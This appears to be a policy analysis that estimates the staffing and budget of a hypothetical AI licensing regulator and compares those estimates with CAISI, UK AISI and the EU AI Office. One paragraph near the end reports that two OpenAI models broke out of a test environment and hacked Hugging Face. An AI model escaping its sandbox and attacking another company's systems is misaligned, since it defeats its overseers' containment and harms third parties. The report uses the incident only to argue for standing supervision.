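A licensing regulator with a moderate caseload would need about 270 staff and $125 million a year. If the law covered only a few companies and reviews went quickly, about 90 people and $40 million might be enough. A broad law with slow reviews could require about 1,000 people and more than $460 million. In the middle case, only one in six staff are reviewers, excluding support staff, so the total depends more on how many people supervise developers and build tests than on how long each review takes.

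### Three cases

The inputs below are illustrative, since no such regulator exists. The caseloads and the hours for a full review are the low, middle and high estimates made earlier, and an amendment takes a tenth as long as a full review. All three scenarios use 1,500 productive hours per reviewer, one support post for every seven others and a loaded cost of $350,000. The rates for overhead (10%), contracts (10%) and computing (8%) come from the Institute for Progress costing.

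| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full reviews × hours each | 8 × 1,000 | 20 × 2,500 | 60 × 6,000 |
| Amendment reviews × hours each | 12 × 100 | 40 × 250 | 130 × 600 |
| Supervisors per developer | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| **Reviewers** | 6 | 40 | 292 |
| **Supervisors** | 20 | 80 | 300 |
| **Fixed posts** | 50 | 120 | 300 |
| Staff before support | 76 | 240 | 892 |
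| Support staff | 11 | 34 | 127 |
| **Total staff** | 87 | 274 | 1,019 |
| Staff cost | $30.5M | $96.0M | $356.8M |
| Overhead | $3.0M | $9.6M | $35.7M |
| Contracts and computing | $6.0M | $19.0M | $70.6M |
| **Yearly budget** | $39.5M | $124.6M | $463.1M |

The middle case works like this:

1. Twenty full reviews at 2,500 hours take 50,000 hours, and 40 amendments at 250 hours take another 10,000.
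2. Dividing 60,000 hours by 1,500 gives 40 reviewers.
3. Ten developers with eight supervisors each need 80 people.
4. Adding 120 fixed posts brings the staff before support to 240.
5. One support post for every seven of those adds 34 people, for a total of 274.
6. At $350,000 each, they cost $96.0 million.
7. Overhead adds 10 per cent, which makes $105.6 million.
8. Contracts and computing add 18 per cent of that, which makes $124.6 million.

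Each extra reviewer, supervisor or fixed post therefore adds about $519,000 a year, once support and other costs are included.

The supervisor and fixed-post numbers are the least certain. Four supervisors is the team suggested earlier for a smaller developer, and 15 is between the 12 suggested for a leading one and the 20 who supervised Silicon Valley Bank. The 120 fixed posts in the middle case include 95 people to build and run tests and, as a guess, 25 for rules, legal work and security. The 95 is fewer than the 109 testers in the Institute for Progress costing, partly because the review hours already include some of the testing. The 50 fixed posts in the low case are about what the think tank's limited centre would have. The 300 in the high case would cover a body the size of UK AISI in 2025, plus lawyers and rule-writers.

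The computing allowance in the middle case is $8.4 million. Running the models for 20 full reviews would cost $4.7 million to $9.5 million at the prices worked out earlier, so the allowance could run short if the newest models are expensive to run. The totals leave out the cost of building a secure computing facility.

### Are 1,500 hours and $350,000 realistic?

The White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to calculate productive hours from the leave staff take, not the leave they earn (*Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)*, 2025).

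Two American regulators publish their results. The FDA starts with 2,080 paid hours and subtracts 88 for public holidays, 160 for annual leave, 80 for sick leave, 100 for training, 176 for general administration, 212 for travel and 104 for meetings. That leaves 1,160 hours, according to the Federal Register's *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025). The NRC uses 1,481 hours, down from 1,507 a year earlier, partly because the pandemic years, when staff took unusually little leave, are dropping out of its average.

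Much of the gap comes from travel, which the NRC does not list among its deductions. Adding travel back raises the FDA's figure to 1,372. AI reviewers would do most of their work at a desk, so the NRC's figure is the better guide, and 1,500 is only slightly generous.

The loaded cost per employee also looks reasonable. The FDA expects to pay an average of $367,125, made up of $225,917 for pay and benefits, $116,581 for equipment, IT and administration, and $24,627 for rent. Removing the separate 10 per cent for overhead, which may count some costs twice, would cut the middle case to $113 million.

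The NRC's accounts, by contrast, suggest that the middle case may be too low. The NRC calculates its hourly rate by spreading $788.9 million over 1,582 employees who work directly on regulation, or about $499,000 each, including their support. The comparable figure in the middle case, before contracts and computing, is $440,000. At the NRC's cost per employee, an AI regulator would need about $14 million more.

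### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time.

| Change | Extra staff | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Double the fixed posts, to 240 | 137 | $62M |
| Double the supervisors, to 16 per developer | 91 | $42M |
| Double the hours for every review and amendment | 46 | $21M |
| Raise support staff to 30 per cent, as at the NRC | 38 | $17M |
| Use the FDA's 1,160 productive hours | 13 | $6M |
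| Pay all 40 reviewers a salary of $600,000 | 0 | $19M |
| Use the FDA's cost per employee | 0 | $6M |

Fixed posts affect the total most because they make up half of the staff before support staff are added. Their number is also mostly the regulator's choice, since it decides how many of its own tests to build, unlike the number of applications it receives. Supervision has the second-largest effect, and the evidence on it is weaker. Twenty supervisors per developer, the Silicon Valley Bank figure, would cost as much as doubling the fixed posts.

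The total depends less on review hours than on the number of fixed posts. There would be as many reviewers as fixed posts only if a full review took 7,500 hours, three times the middle estimate. Handing a fifth of the review work to outside bodies would therefore save only about $4 million, not counting their fees.

With a heavier caseload, the total depends more on review hours than on fixed posts. Thirty full reviews at 6,000 hours each and 60 amendments at 600 hours each would take 144 reviewers. Doubling those hours would add 165 staff and $75 million, a larger increase than doubling the fixed posts would cause. The nuclear comparison suggested that 6,000 hours is quite possible, so a government should not treat review time as a minor cost until it has timed some real reviews.

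### From $40 million to over $1 billion

The high case costs about 12 times as much as the low case, and no single input explains the gap. Excluding support staff, the high case has 816 more people: 286 reviewers, 280 supervisors and 250 in fixed posts. The number of reviewers increases most, from six to 292, because the formula multiplies the number of reviews by the hours per review, and both are higher in the high case.

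The total exceeds $1 billion only if reviews take about as much work as those in nuclear licensing. Suppose the law covered 25 developers, and they filed 100 full applications and 200 amendments a year. If each full review took 20,000 hours and each amendment took 1,500, the regulator would need 1,533 reviewers. The NRC budgets close to 20,000 hours in one year for certifying a small reactor design. With 15 supervisors per developer and 300 fixed posts, the regulator would have about 2,500 staff and cost $1.15 billion, roughly 30 times the low case. Cutting the hours to 6,000 per full review and 600 per amendment would nearly halve the cost, to $600 million.

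Even the $463 million case is probably too pessimistic, because every input in it is high at once. A law with a low computing threshold covers more models, but many of the extra models are well behind the frontier, and reviewers should be able to assess them faster. If the average full review in the high case took 2,500 hours and the average amendment took 250, the budget would fall to $375 million.

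### When applications arrive together

All of these totals are based on work arriving evenly through the year, but it can be very uneven. England's Building Safety Regulator must approve plans for tall residential buildings before construction starts, and a new levy on builders was due on 1 October 2026. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows applications for high-risk buildings rising from 17 in July to 34 in August and 64 in September, then falling to six in October. A staff sized for the average of those four months would have faced about twice that load in September.

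An AI licensing law could cause a similar rush if it raised fees or tightened standards on a fixed date. Even without a rush, a regulator with only enough staff for its average workload will miss deadlines. In the middle case, full reviews alone occupy 33 of the 40 reviewers. Those 33 can finish five reviews in each 13-week quarter, about the 90 days that the 2024 Senate bill allowed. Suppose 20 applications arrive during the year, always on the first day of a quarter, and reviewers take the oldest first.

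| Quarter | New applications | Finished on time | Finished late | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ten of the 20 applications miss the deadline, although the regulator has exactly enough reviewers for the year's work. The reviewers have time for five more reviews in the first half of the year, but no other applications have arrived by then. Meeting every deadline in the third quarter would take 67 reviewers.

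The arrivals in that example are deliberately uneven. If applications instead arrived independently, at an average of five a quarter, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events. More than five would arrive in 38 per cent of quarters. To have room for all new applications in at least 95 per cent of quarters, the regulator would need capacity for nine, which means 60 reviewers instead of 33. The extra 27 would add about $14 million a year. A bigger caseload needs proportionately less spare capacity. With an average of 15 a quarter, as in the high case, the same standard requires capacity for 22. Real applications may well cluster more than independent arrivals would, since developers have reason to respond quickly to a rival's release with their own.

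A regulator can also cover a peak in workload without adding permanent reviewers. The fire-safety trade body FIA's *Gateway 2 Approvals Rise to 82% Reports Building Safety Regulator* describes 176 internal staff working on building applications, supported by 506 outside specialists. The building regulator also checks applications for completeness, sorts them by type and rejects those too poor to fix. It reports that well-prepared applications move about 50 per cent faster.

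These measures have not been enough to meet the legal deadline. The law allows 12 weeks, according to Housing Today, but the median approval for new buildings and conversions took 20 weeks in the period to 1 November. Approvals were late even though the regulator had 360 employees in June 2025 and money to recruit more (Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator* (2025)). In a House of Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator*, one speaker said that the regulator had at first relied on seconded specialists, which delayed the creation of review teams, and that inspectors were scarce everywhere. Qualified AI reviewers are scarcer still, so a licensing regulator would need contracts with outside specialists in place before a rush began.

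### How fast could it hire?

A new agency can't employ 274 people on its first day. Under OMB's rules, an agency can't count staff for a new programme until the activity begins, and someone hired halfway through the year counts as half a full-time equivalent.

The fastest recent American example is probably the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in July 2010. It had 58 employees that October and 1,335 three years later, when it was still below its planned size, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Staffing Up 2,200% Over Two Years as Young Agency Ramps Up* (2014). It took a little over two years to pass 1,000 employees, about the size of the high case.

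An AI regulator would struggle to match that, because the CFPB took many of its staff from existing agencies, and no government has hundreds of officials who know how to review a frontier safety case. CFPB's *Growing our Human Capital* (2012) records that 232 of the first 663 employees transferred from other agencies along with their duties. After a year of operation, about 60 per cent of the workforce had come from some part of government, including the bank regulators.

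Small technical offices may be a closer match. The Office of Financial Research, which the same law created to study risks in the financial system, had 12 full-time employees in 2011 and planned in its budget to have 282 in 2013, according to American Banker's *CFPB Budget to Increase 32% in 2013*. UK AISI, created in 2023, had about 250 staff by August 2025, growing by roughly 125 people a year. Some of its recruits go through six hiring stages and then need security clearance, according to its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

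If a licensing regulator also grew at a steady 125 people a year, it would reach the middle case's staffing level early in the third year.

| Year | Staff at year end | Average staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 63 | $28M |
| 2 | 250 | 188 | $85M |
| 3 | 274 | 272 | $124M |

The figure of 125 is net of departures. If staff stayed only two years on average, the regulator would have to hire about 137 people a year just to keep 274 posts filled.

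Money alone would not speed this up much, so the law's timetable has to allow time for it. The CFPB began operating a year after its law was signed and received its full powers six months after that. An AI regulator growing at UK AISI's pace would have more than the low case's 87 people by the end of its first year. If it hired reviewers and supervisors early instead of filling all its test-building posts first, it could start by licensing the five largest developers, then extend the rules to the other developers in the third year.

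## How far short are current budgets and staff?

The middle case budget of $125 million is about 12 times that of CAISI, the American testing institute, and 1.4 times that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. The middle case staff of 274 is nearly four times the number of people who enforce the rules on general-purpose models at the EU AI Office. But none of these bodies licenses AI, so the multiples are a poor guide to how many people each would have to hire. UK AISI might need another 165 people to take on licensing without giving up its present work, even though it looks almost large enough already.

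### CAISSI: $10 million and perhaps 20 people

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November 2026. It received the same sum in each of the two previous fiscal years, FedScoop found. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST, the centre's parent agency, to spend at least $55 million on AI research but no more than $10 million through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress used a figure of about $15 million, and the difference may be one-off money, such as a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal IT projects.

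NIST's 2027 budget submission gives no separate headcount for the centre. It lists 82 full-time equivalents for all of the agency's AI work in 2026, on a budget of $56 million. At that ratio, $10 million would pay for about 15 people. At the Institute for Progress's full cost of $456,000 a person, the same amount would pay for about 22. The centre may have people on loan, but it has also lost staff, and the head of NIST is also its acting director.

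Official documents give the administration's fiscal 2027 request for the centre as both $27 million and $28 million. NIST's submission adds an increase of $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, add $17 million to the same base and get $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) splits the $17 million into $16.053 million for the centre and $0.947 million to adjust the existing AI budget, mainly for inflation. The $11 million base is probably the current $10 million plus that same adjustment, in which case the $28 million figure includes the adjustment twice. Counted once, the adjustment brings the total to exactly $27 million ($10 million plus $0.947 million plus $16.053 million).

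The increase would pay for 34 new posts. NIST expects to fill them gradually, so they amount to 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Most are for scientists and engineers on salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000, and none is for a lawyer. Pay and benefits would take about a third of the money, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services and equipment. The whole increase comes to $472,000 per new post, close to the Institute for Progress figure.

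NIST forecasts that with the increase, the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, the centre would publish four. By comparison, the middle caseload has 20 full reviews and 40 amendments a year, each of which needs a decision as well as test results. Even the forecast of four may be too high, because the centre has recently stopped publishing its reports. It may still be testing models privately, but outsiders can no longer judge its capacity from its published work.

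Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32–28 in May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and $119 million less than in 2026. The laboratory total doesn't show how much the centre would receive, but NIST would have little room to expand one programme without cutting others.

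The summary that opens the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST but gives no figure for the centre. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep agencies' funding at the previous year's level, so $10 million is still the right figure for comparison.

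### UK AISI: £69 million and about 250 people

The best official figure for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is £69 million for 2025-26, from the *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That figure covers only research and development, and DSIT says it is not a firm spending commitment. It is £3 million more than the initial allocation, which matches the £66 million per financial year that AISI reports.

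The £360 million cited in press reports is the government's total backing for UK AISI, not its yearly budget. It would last just over five years at £69 million a year. The Star converts £360 million to about $480 million, which makes £69 million about $92 million. At that rate, CAISI's budget is about a ninth of UK AISI's, close to the Associated Press's "one-eighth".

UK AISI's budget also leaves out its priority access to the government's public computing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion and is shared with other researchers. An American licensing regulator without such access would have to rent the computing or rely on developers to provide it.

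Counts of the institute's staff range from about 100 to 250. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but that figure probably leaves out non-technical staff, since the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. Voss's count of 150 is lower than Transformer's 250 because it is older.

The budget is more consistent with a staff of 250 than with 100. For 250 people, $92 million is $368,000 each, slightly above the loaded cost of $350,000 used in the three cases. For 100 people, it would be $920,000 each, which is hard to believe when most salaries go no higher than £145,000. Grants to outside researchers account for some of the spending, but the institute puts those at just over £15 million.

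### EU AI Office: 145 people, about half on enforcement

The EU AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Joana Soares. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 38 of them worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Office is part of a larger Commission department and seems to have no published budget of its own. At the Institute for Progress rate, the 72 people in those two groups would cost about $33 million a year.

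Other counts of the safety team differ only slightly. Earlier in 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives a figure of 36. Hiring and departures could easily account for the difference.

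At the AI Office, 36 to 40 people evaluate the most advanced models, and about 72 work on enforcement if the compliance team is included. The figure of 72 is generous because the office also supervises some ordinary AI products, such as systems built into very large online platforms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

The Commission has proposed the 38 extra posts that Fortune reported in August, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that about 40 posts should become available across the two teams during 2027. That would bring the teams to about 110 people, well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models.

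The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has at last appointed a chief scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. Even so, Voss and four other members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

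### The gaps as multiples

The table divides each estimate by what the three bodies have now. A multiple of 2.0 means the estimate is twice the current level, and a multiple below 1.0 means the body already exceeds the estimate. The table compares CAISSI and UK AISI by budget, and the EU AI Office by the 72 people in its two enforcement teams.

| Estimate | Size | CAISSI ($10M) | UK AISI ($92M) | EU AI Office (72 people) |
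|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, limited | $26M, 57 people | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Institute for Progress, equipped | $84M, 184 people | 8.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155M, 107–231 people | 6.7–15.5 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.5–3.2 |
| Obernolte and Trahan | $100M, 219 people | 10.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Pour Demain | $73M, 160 people | 7.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Voss | $91M, 200 people | 9.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
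| **Licensing regulator, low case** | $40M, 87 people | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Licensing regulator, middle case** | $125M, 274 people | 12.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| **Licensing regulator, high case** | $463M, 1,019 people | 46 | 5.0 | 14 |

CAISI is smaller than every estimate in the table, including the one for a limited testing institute, so it is short of resources for its existing job, with or without licensing. The 2027 request would almost exactly close the gap with the testing institute estimate. The middle estimate would then be 4.6 times CAISI's size, down from 12.5 times.

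UK AISI already has about as much money as the Institute for Progress estimates a fully equipped American institute would need, though UK AISI was one of the comparisons used for that estimate.

The choice of what to count can change these multiples more than a round of hiring would. If CAISI could draw on all of NIST's $56 million AI budget, the middle-case budget would be 2.2 times its resources instead of 12.5 times. Counting only the EU safety team raises the EU staff multiple from 3.8 to 7.2, and counting the whole AI Office lowers it to 1.9. The 3.8 also slightly overstates the EU's shortfall, because the middle case's 274 people include support staff and the EU's 72 probably do not. Without support staff, the middle case has 240 people and the multiple is 3.3.

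### What each body would have to add

CAISI and UK AISI can't block a model's release, and the EU AI Office acts mainly after release. Giving any of them a licensing regulator's budget would not provide the right mix of staff.

UK AISI shows how much this matters. In the middle case, the regulator has 95 people to build and run tests, and UK AISI's technical staff could probably fill that role. But the institute has nobody whose job is to decide applications or supervise a licensed company. If it kept all its present work and took on the middle caseload, it would need:

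- 40 reviewers
- 80 supervisors
- 25 people for rules, legal work and security
- 21 support staff

That is 166 more people, for a total of about 416. At the middle case's cost of $519,000 per post before support, the extra 145 would add $75 million a year and bring the institute's budget to $167 million, about 1.8 times its current level rather than 1.4 times. The institute could manage with less if it gave up some research, such as its work on how chatbots influence political opinions, or if its policy and operations teams took on some of the new jobs.

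In the low case, Britain's main obstacle would be a lack of legal power rather than a lack of money. Licensing five developers would take six reviewers and 20 supervisors, and an institute with 250 staff could probably find or hire them within a year. But it could not refuse a licence until Parliament gave it the power to do so.

The EU AI Office's 38 safety staff could review nearly all the applications in the middle case, but only if they had the right expertise and did nothing else. They would provide about 57,000 productive hours a year, and the reviews would take 60,000. The 34 people in the compliance team would then have to supervise ten developers, build tests, write rules and defend decisions in court, work that takes 200 people in the middle case.

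In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU learned about it "from a corporate blog". A standing supervisor assigned to OpenAI would have had a good chance of hearing about the escape before the public did, though they might not have prevented it.

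CAISI would have to build a licensing staff almost from scratch. The 34 posts in its 2027 request roughly match the 33 reviewers needed for full reviews in the middle case. But Congress would be funding those posts to test models and publish reports, so the centre would still need additional reviewers, supervisors and lawyers.

Licensing power would also make it easier to get access to models. The EU AI Office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A licensing regulator could refuse to accept an application until it had the access and information it needed. Its staff would spend less time negotiating than staff at a testing institute, so comparing headcounts may slightly overstate the staffing gap.

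### The comparison with developers' spending

Critics often compare these budgets with what AI companies spend. Kabir reported that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in one quarter. At that rate, CAISSI's annual budget would cover Anthropic's staff costs for about 13 hours, UK AISI's for five days, and the middle case's for less than a week.

This is useful evidence about hiring, since a licensing regulator has to recruit from the same small group of people. It also shows that the industry could fund its own regulation. If ten developers shared the $125 million equally, each would pay $12.5 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on pay in 16 hours. An equal fee would burden smaller developers more, so the fee would probably have to depend on revenue.

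At the prices worked out earlier, running the tests for a full review would cost roughly $240,000 to $470,000. That is less than half of one per cent of $100 million, the training cost at which the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would start to cover a model. The share would rise if testers needed much longer runs.

None of this determines how many people the regulator needs. Anthropic pays much of its staff compensation in shares, so if the share price doubled, the gap between the company's spending and the regulator's would widen sharply, but reviewers would have no more applications to read. A training run that costs ten times as much may still produce only one model, with one safety case for the regulator to review.

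A fixed percentage has the same problem. One per cent of Anthropic's yearly pay bill would be $68 million, so five developers of that size would bring in $340 million. Half a per cent would bring in $170 million, and 2 per cent $680 million. A legislature could not work out which percentage to choose from the work that licensing involves, and the amount raised would change every year with pay and share prices.

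Developers' spending affects the regulator's workload when it leads to more releases, unfamiliar kinds of model or longer court cases. The sizing formula already includes these effects through the number of reviews, the hours per review and the number of legal staff. A government that wants its regulator to keep up with the industry would do better to track those numbers than to set the budget as a share of what developers spend.
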